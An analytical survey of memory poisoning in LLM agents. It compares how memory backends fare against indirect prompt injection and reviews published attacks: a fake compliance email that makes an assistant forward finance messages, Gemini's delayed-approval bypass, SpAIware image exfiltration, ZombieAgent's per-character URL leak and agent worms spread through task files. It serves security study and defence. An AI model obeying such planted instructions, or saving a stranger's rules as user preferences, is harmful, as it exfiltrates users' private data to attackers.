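# Agent memory as an attack surface: tool-written lists, retrieval and sliding windows compared

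## What kinds of memory do agents have, and how can an attack pass through them?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) carries out tasks by using tools. A tool is a software function, such as one that reads an inbox or sends a message. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model writes its final reply.

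All of that text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that a model can read at once. The window holds the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, as well as the user's requests and every tool result. A session is one conversation or task, and it starts with a fresh context window. Using a model does not change the model itself, so an agent with no added memory system starts each session with no record of earlier ones.

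Agent memory keeps information for later use, so a user who has given her manager's name once doesn't have to give it again. It also creates a security problem, because agents read a great deal of text written by strangers. If part of a stranger's email ends up in memory, it can affect what the agent does weeks later, after the email has left the context window. Researchers call this memory poisoning. How well the attack works depends a lot on how the memory is built.

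The component that decides what an agent stores between sessions, and what it gets back, is the memory backend. It writes, it stores and it reads. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, define a memory system as a triple (S, W, R): S is the store, W is a function that turns the current context into an update of the store, and R is a function that takes a query and picks out some of the stored entries. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write out the same idea over a series of sessions:

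$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the content of memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is the full record of that session, and $x_t$ is the user's request at its start. $U$ is the backend's write operation and $\rho$ is its read operation. The returned text $c_t$ goes into the context window next to the request before the model starts to reason. Some real backends instead write in the middle of a conversation and read again at every turn. An attacker can reach memory through $\tau_t$ because it contains tool results as well as the user's own words.

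### Four backends

*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared four memory backends on one simulated email assistant, which could read and search an inbox and send, forward and reply to messages. It tested each backend on its own.

In explicit tool memory, the agent keeps a list of entries about its user, such as preferences, reminders and contact details, and adds to it by calling a memory tool. In this test the tool was called `update_memory`, and the system prompt told the agent to use it when the user asked to "remember", "store" or "save" something. At every turn the program inserted the complete list into the system prompt, without a search that could rank entries or miss one. A person can also open the list and read it.

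Retrieval-augmented memory (RAG, from "retrieval-augmented generation") stores past conversation text and searches it. Piet and colleagues split the conversation into 512-character chunks and computed an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. At each turn, the backend used the user's current message as the query and put the eight closest chunks at the front of the context. Retrieval therefore added at most 4,096 characters of past conversation, however long the history was.

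In extraction memory, also called agentic memory, a language model processes the conversation before anything is stored. The test used Mem0, a popular open-source package, in its default settings. Mem0's extraction model reads each turn and distils it into short, self-contained facts. It then compares the new facts with the old ones, removes duplicates and resolves contradictions, so the store holds a continually revised picture of the user, whereas a RAG store holds a growing log. At each turn, Mem0 retrieves the ten facts most similar to the current message. Other extraction packages store memories in different forms. Among the five systems that Yang and colleagues tested, A-MEM writes linked notes and Graphiti builds a graph of entities and relations.

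With a sliding window, the agent's only memory is the raw history in its context window. Once that history exceeds the model's limit, the program cuts the oldest tokens. Piet and colleagues included this as a baseline to represent agents that have no dedicated long-term memory.

### Which products use which design

The big commercial assistants combine these designs, and the combination changes over time. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a saved list, which the model added to during the conversation, mostly on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that builds memories from past chats without being asked, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole system on top of that process. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the 2026 version, gives this history. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, still describes the list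 as an option, now labeled "legacy".

Anthropic has moved in roughly the opposite direction. Its older memory for the Claude app summarised a user's chats once a day. The newer one saves individual topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and a separate feature searches old conversations. Developers who build their own agents on Claude can use a file-based design, described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*.

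| Product | How text gets in | How it comes back | Closest backend | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, current memory | A background process synthesises memories from many chats | ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a reply | Extraction memory, with further sources beside it | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, legacy saved memories | The model adds items to a list during the conversation | ChatGPT uses the items to personalise later chats | Explicit tool memory | OpenAI |
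| Claude app | Claude saves topics as the user chats | Topics carry over to new conversations; a RAG search of past chats runs as a tool call | Explicit tool memory plus RAG | Anthropic |
| Claude memory tool for developers | Claude creates and edits files by tool call | Claude looks at the directory, then opens files on demand | Explicit tool memory for writing, selective reading | Anthropic |

The "closest backend" column is a judgement, and the match for the current ChatGPT is loose. ChatGPT's memory can draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, so it may reach text that an outsider sent even if no earlier chat mentioned it. The explicit list in the Trojan Hippo test follows the pattern of ChatGPT's saved memories, so results on that list apply more directly to the legacy option than to the current default.

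None of these products works by plain truncation. The closest method is compaction, which Anthropic offers alongside the memory tool. When a conversation nears the context window's limit, the server summarises the older part instead of dropping it.

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels that can lead an agent to write to memory, which can't be inferred from the storage format alone. An agent may write because some text explicitly tells it to. It may also write because the system prompt contains a standing policy, such as to save anything relevant, and the model judges that a passage qualifies. Compaction can trigger a write when the context fills up or the session ends, and an attacker can make this happen sooner by sending long text. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, which is more dangerous if poisoned because the agent later follows it step by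 step. One product can have several of these channels. Claude's developer tool, for example, automatically includes a standing policy to record progress as the work proceeds, and it will presumably also write when a user asks.

Agents differ just as much in how they read memory. Of the two agents Dash and colleagues tested, Hermes loads a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw sees old entries only if it calls a search tool.

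### How a stranger's text gets obeyed

The attacks discussed here rely on indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. They work because a model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can label an email as data and train the model to respect the label, but nothing structural separates data from commands, and Dash and colleagues add that models are unreliable at telling which source a passage came from. Security researchers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, in which a program with authority is tricked into using it for someone who has none.

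If an agent has no memory, the harm from an attack usually ends with the session. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that acts on the email may leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the false preference may leak every invoice from then on.

Storing text in memory can also make a model trust it more. The email first arrives as a tool result, which developers train models to treat with some suspicion. When the same content returns from memory, it typically arrives in the system prompt, which models learn to trust highly. Piet and colleagues argue that this lets a stored payload (the malicious text that the attacker wants stored and later obeyed) get past defences that only check tool results.

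For the attack to succeed in a later session, the trigger session, three things have to happen. The backend writes the payload into memory. It returns the payload to the context in the trigger session. The agent then acts on it. Each of these presupposes the one before, so the chance of success breaks up exactly:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{returned} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{returned})$$

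The vertical bar means "given that". As an invented example, suppose a backend stores the payload in 80% of attempts, returns a stored payload in half of the trigger sessions, and the agent obeys half of the returned payloads. The attack then works 20% of the time. Reducing any one of these rates to zero stops the attack, so Piet and colleagues sort their defences by the step each one targets.

The factors depend on one another through the payload. A longer text may have a better chance of swaying a well-trained model, but a backend that stores short pieces will split it up and may then return only a fragment. An attacker who tunes the wording wants the highest product of the factors, and the wording that is best for one can be poor for another.

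The formula also covers only one trigger session, while a stored entry gets many. Write $q$ for the chance that a given later session both returns a stored payload and ends in the attacker's action. If sessions were independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ sessions would be

$$P(\text{written}) \times \left(1 - (1-q)^n\right)$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $n = 20$, the bracket is already about 0.88. Sessions aren't independent, because the same model keeps processing the same entry, so this shows little more than the direction of the effect. It does explain why a low rate per session is not very reassuring when the entry never leaves the store.

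Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the original entry keeps coming back, from propagation, where later writes create new entries that contain the payload or add it to harmless ones. If an agent obeys the payload even once, the session record describes what it did, and the backend may store that record too. Deleting the original entry would then not be enough to remove the payload.

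### One email, four backends

Suppose an attacker wants a particular person's income figures and writes to her from a free email account. In the Trojan Hippo test, the attacker controls the sender field, subject and body of his own messages, but cannot pose as the user or alter other people's mail. The body of his email contains a payload that gives the agent a reason to save a rule that whenever the user brings up her taxes, the agent sends what she wrote to the attacker's address. When she asks the agent to go through her inbox, it calls the reading tool, which puts the email in the context window.

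If the assistant has explicit tool memory, an entry reaches the list only when the agent's own model calls `update_memory`. The model's instructions tell it to make that call when the user asks, so the attacker has to get it to mistake a stranger's text for a user's request, or to save the text anyway. The model also chooses the wording of the entry. Once the entry is saved, the program automatically includes the whole list in the context window at every turn of every session, whatever the topic. When taxes come up, the model decides whether to call the sending tool.

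Under RAG, a fixed routine splits up the transcript and indexes all of it, without a model judging what deserves storing. How a payload can enter memory therefore depends on what the transcript includes. Piet and colleagues describe the indexed text as user and assistant messages, in which case the payload enters only if the assistant repeats it, for example when reporting what the inbox contains. But when they explain their defences, they also mention tool outputs. If those are indexed too, the email itself could enter directly.

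Weeks later, the user's tax question becomes the search query, and a similarity ranking determines whether the payload's chunk is among the top eight. The attacker never sees this ranking, but he can improve his odds by filling the email with text about taxes. If a chunk boundary falls between the payload's condition and its action, the search may return one without the other. As before, the agent's response to the returned chunks depends on its model.

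In Mem0, an extraction model picks out the facts to store and doesn't carry out the user's task. The attacker therefore wants a rule that reads like a fact about the user and keeps its meaning after the extraction model rewords it. Later conversations can still change or remove the rule, because Mem0 keeps merging and correcting its stored facts. A similarity ranking then selects ten facts to retrieve, and if the rule is among them, the agent's model reads it in the extraction model's wording.

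A sliding window keeps the most recent history without summarising or searching it. The conversation about the email stays there unchanged until the user and the agent produce enough new text to push it out. If it is still there at tax time, the agent's model receives the payload as part of a long transcript.

A user might catch an attack that passes through a tool-written list, since she can read the list and notice an odd entry. Piet and colleagues observe that users usually can't inspect RAG stores and vector databases.

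### What the attacker can touch

The attacker in this story can only send email, but other research considers attackers with more access. In AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024), the attacker puts poisoned records directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base. In MINJA (Dong et al., 2025), he is a malicious user who talks to the agent normally, and the agent's own answers become the poisoned records that it later retrieves. MINJA threatens other users mainly when they share a memory store with the attacker, and most personal assistants keep a separate store for each user.

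In the weakest of these positions, the attacker controls only content that the agent reads. Piet and colleagues, Dash and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all assume this position. It is also the most realistic one for a personal assistant, because users don't want to attack themselves and outsiders can't access the assistant's memory directly.

Success rates for attackers in different positions are not directly comparable. An attacker with direct write access has P(written) = 1 by assumption, so his success rate reflects only the last two factors of the formula. Piet and colleagues cite a success rate above 80% for AgentPoison, with fewer than one record in a thousand poisoned. If an attacker limited to email could get the same text stored in a quarter of his attempts, and all else stayed equal, his rate would be about 20%, even though the memory would be no safer. A malicious user's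 rate is harder to convert, because he also has to get his text written but does so through the channel that the agent is supposed to obey.

Studies that put the attacker in the same weak position still differ in their conditions. In Piet and colleagues' study, the attacker knows the system prompt, the backend and the tools. They reason that a defence that stops this attacker will also stop one who knows less. In Dash and colleagues' study, the attacker does not know which model the agent uses. For email, Slack and web pages, Dash and colleagues place the payload in a labelled block next to the user's request, whereas Piet and colleagues have the agent fetch it with a tool.

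The papers also use the same terms for different measurements. Piet and colleagues count an attack as successful when the user's data reaches the attacker, the last step of the attack. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of cases in which the payload is written to memory, whether or not the agent ever acts on it. Their separate "retrieval success rate" measures how often a written entry goes on to influence the agent's behaviour. Yang and colleagues use that second term for the share of all later sessions in which some part of the payload is retrieved, whether or not it affects behaviour, and they include sessions from runs where the backend never stored the payload. A 60% attack success rate can therefore mean that 60% of attacks stole data or only that 60% wrote an entry to memory, possibly with no further effect, depending on the paper.

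## Which kind of memory was attacked most successfully in the same test?

A fair comparison of memory backends changes only the memory and keeps the attacker, the agent and the measure of success the same. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) compared four backends this way on one simulated email assistant in *Trojan Hippo Bench*. The paper is a revision of *Trojan Hippo* for a security workshop in November 2026, so this is the same team as Piet and colleagues. The results for undefended agents are unchanged from the May 2026 version.

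Which backend did worst depends on the model. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ran the assistant, the attack worked in at least 80% of cases on every backend, and the differences between backends were too small to rank them. With GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the attack worked in 85% of cases on Mem0 and 80% on RAG, but only 15% on explicit tool memory.

### How the experiment worked

The attacker wants whatever the user later tells the agent about one of five sensitive topics: finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents. For each topic, Das and colleagues wrote message templates and filled them with invented details. In the tax example, the user gives an employer, a salary of $84,900 and some freelance income, and asks what is deductible. The attack succeeds only if the agent emails the attacker every personal detail in the message, though the wording may differ slightly.

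In each run, the agent first reads an inbox containing the malicious email. It then works through N harmless sessions (100 in the main results). In the next session, the user brings up the sensitive topic. The harmless sessions come from a modified version of LoCoMo, a method for generating long conversation histories from a description of a person and a timeline of events in that person's life.

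Das and colleagues generated the attack emails by evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly varies its best candidates and keeps the variants that do better. They reason that current models filter out naive injections and that tuning an email by hand for every backend would take too long. In each round, a language model proposes eight new versions of the email. The program runs the agent on each version in a fresh environment and checks whether the data reaches the attacker. Another language model scores the attempt from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements. The program keeps its pool varied in length and wording to stop the search from narrowing too early. It stops at a perfect score or after 40 rounds, or about 320 emails.

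The program ran a separate search for every topic and backend, so each backend got an email written for it. This is much fairer than using one fixed email, which might happen to suit one kind of memory. Each search used one training case. Das and colleagues then tested the winning email on four new cases from the same topic, with different templates and personal details. With five topics, that made 20 test cases for every combination of model and backend.

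### Success rates after 100 harmless sessions

| Backend | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with the emails for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5% (1–24) | 0% (0–16) | 0% (0–16) |
| Explicit tool memory | 85% (64–95) | 15% (5–36) | 5% (1–24) |
| Mem0 (extraction memory) | 80% (58–92) | 85% (64–95) | 0% (0–16) |
| RAG | 85% (64–95) | 80% (58–92) | 70% (48–85) |
| Sliding window | 100% (84–100) | 60% (39–78) | 35% (18–57) |

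The percentages come from Das and colleagues. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated here with Wilson's method for 20 independent cases. Roughly, each interval contains the underlying success rates reasonably compatible with the observed count.

The row for an agent without memory is a control, because no memory carries the payload between sessions. The attack still succeeded once with Gemini, on a health case. Perhaps the agent opened the inbox again in the trigger session and found the email there.

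### What 20 cases can show

The Gemini results show that every kind of memory tested was badly exposed, but they don't establish which kind was the most exposed. The attack succeeded in all 20 cases on the sliding window, 17 on explicit memory and on RAG, and 16 on Mem0. If the sliding window and Mem0 were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 11% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). For the gap between the sliding window and either explicit memory or RAG, the figure is about 23%.

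The number of runs is unclear. According to the workshop version, each figure averages the 20 cases over three seeds (repeat runs with different random choices), for a total of 60 runs. But every overall figure is a multiple of 5, and every figure for a single topic is a multiple of 25, as expected from one result per case. Sixty runs would normally also give values such as 58% or 83%, so the tables may show only one seed. Even if they average three, repeating the same 20 cases adds little information about how the attack would do on new ones, so 20 is the safer number to use.

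Even 20 is generous, because the four cases within a topic all use the same email. If the search happened to find a poor email for a topic, all four cases are likely to fail together. The breakdown by topic, in percent, shows how often this happened:

| Topic | Gemini: explicit | Gemini: Mem0 | Gemini: RAG | Gemini: window | GPT-5-mini: explicit | GPT-5-mini: Mem0 | GPT-5-mini: RAG | GPT-5-mini: window |
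|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Health | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Legal | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Tax | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Identity | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 100 |

With Gemini and Mem0, four of the five emails worked in all of their cases and the fifth worked in none. The sample is therefore closer to five emails than to 20 cases, and the 95% interval for four successes out of five is 38% to 96%.

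GPT-5-mini's 15% on explicit memory comes entirely from the tax topic, where the attack worked in three of four cases. The other four emails failed in all 16 of theirs. On Mem0, by contrast, four emails worked every time and the fifth worked once. If one treats the topic as the unit, Mem0 did worse than explicit memory in all five topics. With two equally vulnerable backends, the chance that all five comparisons point the same way is

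$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 6\%.$$

With only five topics, such a test can't give a stronger result than this, because it ignores the size of the differences. But a gap between mostly 0% and mostly 100% is hard to attribute to luck in the choice of cases. RAG did worse than explicit memory in every topic except tax. The comparison with the sliding window is much weaker, because the window did worse in three topics, tied in finance and did better in tax.

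The difference between GPT-5-mini's results on explicit memory and its results on Mem0 or RAG is probably real, but it is less clear whether it comes from the memory or from the search. Another search for the same topic and backend might have found a better email. The paper contains some accidental evidence of how much results can vary between searches, because Das and colleagues ran new ones for each defence. One defence cuts every memory entry to 80 characters. Under it, Gemini's finance attack on explicit memory rose from 50% to 100%, and its identity attack on Mem0 rose from 0% to 50%. A length limit should hardly help an attacker, so most of the rise is probably luck in the search. A result for one topic and backend can therefore move by 50 points without any real change in security.

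The search stops at the first perfect score on its one training case, so on an easy target it may stop early, with an email that is only just good enough. That would make the most vulnerable backends look somewhat safer than they are.

### Persistence

Das and colleagues poisoned the Gemini agent once and measured the attack's success rate after different numbers of harmless sessions, from 0 to 100. On all four backends, the rate was high before any harmless sessions and still high after 100. It fluctuated in between, but without a trend.

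To find out why the attack's success rate changed at all, the researchers shuffled the 100 harmless sessions 20 times for RAG and 20 times for the sliding window. The standard deviation of the success rate was 43 percentage points for RAG and 33 for the window. In 14 of the 20 window runs the attack always succeeded, and in the other six it succeeded much less often.

If the six weaker runs all had the same success rate, a standard deviation of 33 points would put that rate near 28% and the window's average over all 20 runs at about 78%. The average would be somewhat higher if the six runs differed from one another. The 100% in the main results then looks like luck in the attacker's favour, and the window's apparent lead over the other backends with Gemini mostly disappears.

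RAG's standard deviation of 43 points is close to the maximum possible for a percentage, about 50 points, which occurs when half of the runs are at 0% and half at 100%, so many runs must have ended near 0% or 100%. Three quarters of runs at 100% and one quarter at 0% would produce about this spread, and so would the reverse. A single measurement of RAG under one order of sessions is therefore a poor guide to its average.

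Das and colleagues attribute the variation to the order of the sessions rather than to randomness in the model's output. They may well be right, since a model would not usually vary this much on identical input. But each shuffled run also generated new model outputs, so separating the two causes would require comparing the shuffled runs with repeated runs in a fixed order.

The persistence curve and its lack of a trend apply to sessions unrelated to the sensitive topic, and only to Gemini.

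### How the email got into memory

The May version of the paper prints one complete attack, on the finance topic with Mem0. The email, supposedly from a compliance office, announces a "capability update for the assistant". It says that whenever finance comes up, the assistant emails the user's full message to a certain address, and presents this as a fact about how the assistant works. It also names a long list of financial subjects, from loans to payroll.

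In this run, the user makes an odd request by asking the agent to print the exact contents of all unread emails, without paraphrasing or summarising. The agent does so, and its reply therefore contains the whole payload. After the harmless sessions, she asks for help with a presentation about her company's finances, including its cash reserves and monthly losses. The agent emails her message to the attacker and then helps her. It also tells her that it has "logged" her inquiry under compliance protocols, which an attentive user could have noticed.

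Asking the agent to print text verbatim helps the attacker most with RAG and the sliding window, where it brings P(written) close to 1, so the success rate mainly reflects the later steps. With Mem0, it at least ensures that the extraction model receives the full text. It helps least with explicit memory, because the agent still has to call the memory tool.

Das and colleagues' defence tests confirm that the payload came in through text that the user didn't write. When they stored only the user's own messages, the attack's success rate on Gemini fell to 5% with RAG and the sliding window and to 10% with Mem0. But the tests don't distinguish the assistant's replies from raw tool results.

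One printed run can't establish how the other runs began. If they all used the same request, the comparison is biased against RAG, Mem0 and the window, the three backends that store conversations automatically. Most people would instead ask whether their inbox contains anything important, and a short summary could omit or garble the payload. The rates for these three backends would then be higher than in ordinary use, and part of GPT-5-mini's gap between explicit memory and the rest would come from the wording of the request.

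This bias can't explain the Gemini results, however. The printed reply didn't help explicit memory to a comparable degree, yet the attack still succeeded in 17 of 20 cases. In nearly all of these, Gemini must have called the memory tool and saved the stranger's rule itself.

### GPT-5 and the strength of the attacker

Das and colleagues also tested the larger GPT-5, but because of the cost, they reused the emails from the GPT-5-mini search unchanged instead of running a new search. This transfer test measures how well an attack developed against one model works on another, and it is easier for the defender to withstand than a search against GPT-5 itself.

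RAG was now the most vulnerable backend at 70%, down from 80% with GPT-5-mini. Mem0 fell from 85% to 0%, the same as an agent with no memory. The sliding window dropped to 35% and explicit memory to 5%. Das and colleagues think Mem0 and explicit memory require more precise wording, so an email written for one model is more likely to fail on another. They expect a full search against GPT-5 would produce considerably higher rates.

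Results from another agent are good evidence that a zero success rate of this kind can be misleading. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) compared several attacks on OpenClaw's memory across six language models. An attack that searched for good wording at test time never succeeded end to end against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's own attack, MemGhost, uses a language model trained to write payloads through reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Against Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 71.4% of cases when the agent was working in the background and 48.2% when it was working in the foreground.

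That comparison used a different search-based attack from the evolutionary search of Das and colleagues, and it tested OpenClaw rather than their email assistant. Even so, GPT-5's 0% on Mem0 and GPT-5-mini's 15% on explicit memory shouldn't be treated as upper limits, because they are the rates that one kind of attacker achieved with one budget. The high rates are more informative, since a better attacker could only raise them.

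### Tests on other agents and newer models

Das and colleagues tested only models from Google and OpenAI. *PerMIT* (2026), which proposes a system for protecting agent memory, runs the Trojan Hippo cases on four models on Amazon's cloud service. But it replaces the benchmark's memory with its own, so it tests PerMIT's protection and doesn't replicate the comparison of backends. It also places each case directly in a fresh store as untrusted output from an email tool, so it doesn't test the effect of how the user asked for her mail.

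*MemSecBench* (2026) comes closer to a second comparison. It uses two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For each pairing of agent and model, it replaces the agent's built-in memory with another backend and measures the share of attacks that succeed from start to finish. Some changes were small, such as the drop from 59.0% to 56.5% when OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched to the linked notes of A-MEM. With GPT-5.5, switching to a graph-based version of Mem0 lowered the rate more, from 57.1% to 41.0%.

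In OpenClaw, ordinary Mem0 lowered the attack success rate by 4.2 to 13.5 points with all three models. But in Hermes with the model MiniMax-M3, it raised the rate from 34.8% to 48.7%. *MemSecBench* concludes that no backend is uniformly safer.

Mem0 may have been about as vulnerable in both agents. For GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, a drop of 4.2 to 13.5 points leaves it between about 44% and 55%, and its 48.7% in Hermes is within that range. Part of the difference may therefore be that Mem0 replaced a more vulnerable built-in memory in OpenClaw than in Hermes, which made it look better in OpenClaw and worse in Hermes. MiniMax-M3 may also account for some of the difference, as the 34.8% comes from that model alone.

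The percentages in the two studies aren't comparable, because the attacks differ and neither of the built-in memories corresponds exactly to one of the four backends in the Trojan Hippo test. In both studies, however, the order of the backends can reverse when the model or the surrounding agent changes. In *MemSecBench*, Mem0 goes from safer than the built-in memory to less safe. In the Trojan Hippo test, it has the highest attack success rate with GPT-5-mini and the lowest with GPT-5.

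## What changes when the agent writes its own memory list?

With explicit tool memory, the model's decision to call the memory tool acts as a gate that an attacker has to get past. Reading has no gate, because a saved entry always comes back with the rest of the list. P(returned | written) is therefore 1, and the chance of success reduces to

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{returned})$$

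The attacker doesn't have to anticipate how the user will phrase her tax question, and he can write rules that apply to every message.

These two factors, how often the model saves the payload and how often it acts on a saved payload, could explain why results for explicit memory differed so much between models in the Trojan Hippo test. The attack's success rate is the product of the two, so neither can be lower than that rate. The attack worked in 85% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so that model must have saved the payload in at least 85% of cases and acted on at least 85% of the payloads it saved. The attack worked in 15% of cases with GPT-5-mini, which could come from a low rate of saving, a low rate of acting, or both.

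GPT-5-mini's results on Mem0 suggest that it didn't save most payloads to its list. The attack worked on Mem0 in 85% of cases, so the model must have acted on returned payloads at least that often. If it acted on list entries just as often, it saved at most 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, of the payloads. This estimate is rough because the emails differed between backends and Mem0 rewords what it stores. A count of memory-tool calls would show how often the model saved.

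Piet and colleagues also couldn't make the gate stricter just by instructing the model. With the other backends, a program can discard everything except the user's own messages before storing anything. With a tool-written list, the model writes each entry in its own words, so the program can't easily tell whether the content came from the user or from an email. Piet and colleagues repeatedly told the model to keep the two apart, found this "very unreliable in practice", and left the combination of a tool-written list and the stricter gate out of their results.

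### ChatGPT and Gemini, 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, the month after OpenAI launched saved memories in ChatGPT, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told the company that outsiders could write to them. He described his tests in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. ChatGPT saved memories with a tool named `bio`, and the saved list appeared at the end of the system prompt. When Rehberger referred to a Google document in a chat, ChatGPT saved every bullet point in it as a memory. Instructions in an uploaded image also made ChatGPT save memories.

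Web pages were harder to use for this attack. ChatGPT read the instructions on Rehberger's page but at first didn't call the memory tool. He suspected a fixed rule that blocked the tool after browsing, but a page that asked for a picture and a new memory together worked two or three times. The model evidently had a tendency to refuse that the right wording could overcome, rather than a fixed rule. OpenAI closed his report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability.

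In June he sent OpenAI a more serious version, which he later published in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A malicious web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to include an invisible image in its replies. The image's web address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the user's message, so the server received the message when the app loaded the image. Because the memory list was loaded into every new chat, one visit to the page exposed all later conversations.

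OpenAI had introduced a check against such images in December 2023, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. It fixed the Mac app in September 2024. This closed the leak, but according to Embrace The Red, a website or document could still make ChatGPT save arbitrary memories.

Google had protected memory writes more heavily. Gemini generally didn't call sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing untrusted material. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger got round this by getting the user to supply the approval. He hid instructions in a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini to summarise it. The summary ended by saying that if the user typed "yes", "sure" or "no", Gemini was to save several false facts, including that Rehberger was 102 years old. It then asked whether he wanted to learn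 more about Einstein. When he answered "yes", Gemini treated this as a request from the user and saved the facts.

Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) recorded the attack in a public monitor of AI incidents the following February. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. When Rehberger published, Google had not announced a fix, though it left open the possibility that the product team might make one.

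In this attack, the user agreed to something the attacker had written. Gemini therefore needed to check what he was agreeing to, as well as whether he had just said something.

### ZombieAgent

By September 2025, OpenAI had restricted how ChatGPT could combine memory with other features. *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, describes two of these restrictions. ChatGPT couldn't use memory in a chat where it used a connector, such as the one for Gmail, and it couldn't open web addresses that an attacker had placed in memory.

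Radware found that the order mattered, because ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector. It could also follow instructions in a file the user shared to change its memory. Radware therefore put the attack in a file that made ChatGPT save two rules. The first was to open an email from the attacker with a particular subject and follow the instructions in it whenever the user sent a message. The second was to save anything sensitive the user shared to memory.

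The saved rule contained no web address and didn't describe the theft. Putting those details in the email apparently let the attack avoid the restriction on addresses in memory. The attacker could presumably also change the instructions later by sending a new email, without having to get past the write gate again.

Another restriction stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address, so to get the data out, Radware put a separate, complete address for each letter and digit in the email. ChatGPT opened them one after another, and the attacker's server could reconstruct the text from the order of the requests.

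Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 and published its findings on 8 January 2026 (Radware, 2026). OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, though Radware doesn't describe the change. In its timeline, Radware claims a 100% success rate for one version of the attack but doesn't give the number of attempts. Like Rehberger's demonstrations, this is good evidence that the attack was possible but much weaker evidence of how often it would have worked on other people. All of these demonstrations used versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that the vendors have since changed.

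### Recommendations planted through links

Companies have found a simpler way to get text into memory. They put the instruction in the user's own message, a practice Microsoft (2026) described in February. A web page has a "Summarize with AI" button that, when clicked, opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links from email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups. Some of the prompts contained complete marketing copy. Anyone can add such a button with free software, which its makers promote as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

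This is hard for the write gate to block. Developers want the model to save something when the user asks, and this request appears in the user's turn, although someone else wrote it. A rule that stores only the user's messages would let it through too. The resulting entry also looks like an ordinary preference. A model or a person might be suspicious of an instruction to forward email to a stranger, but many users have a favourite source for financial news.

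Microsoft's report shows that businesses are trying to influence assistants' memory in ordinary use. It counts attempts, and notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time, but it doesn't show how many memories were changed. For its own assistant, Copilot, Microsoft lists filters for known attack patterns and measures to separate the user's instructions from outside content. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

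### Files that the agent writes and reloads

Agents that run continuously often keep their memory in text files, such as notes, a profile or a list of pending tasks. The agent edits these files by tool call, and the framework (the software that runs the agent) automatically loads some of them into the context window. The files therefore have the same weakness as a memory list, but the framework may load them when no user is present.

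In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) examined three open-source frameworks, which they keep anonymous while the maintainers work on fixes. They wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for files that an agent can change and that later reach the model. It found 31 across the three frameworks, which load 26 of them into the user's part of the prompt and five into the system prompt.

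Zha and Wang then built a worm, an attack that spreads from agent to agent. It mainly used files of pending tasks, which a framework loads on a schedule. The attacker posts a message in a channel that several agents read, and one agent copies the instructions into its task file. When the framework next loads the file, the agent posts the instructions back to the channel, where another agent picks them up. After the first message, the worm reached three agents in a row on each framework without further action by anyone, and it also crossed from one framework to another.

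They write the pattern as

$$W(f) \prec R(f) \prec A$$

where $W(f)$ is a write that puts untrusted text into the file $f$, $R(f)$ is a later read that brings the file back to the model, $A$ is a high-risk action, and $\prec$ means "happens before". From this they conclude that reading is more dangerous than writing, the reverse of the usual view in computer security.

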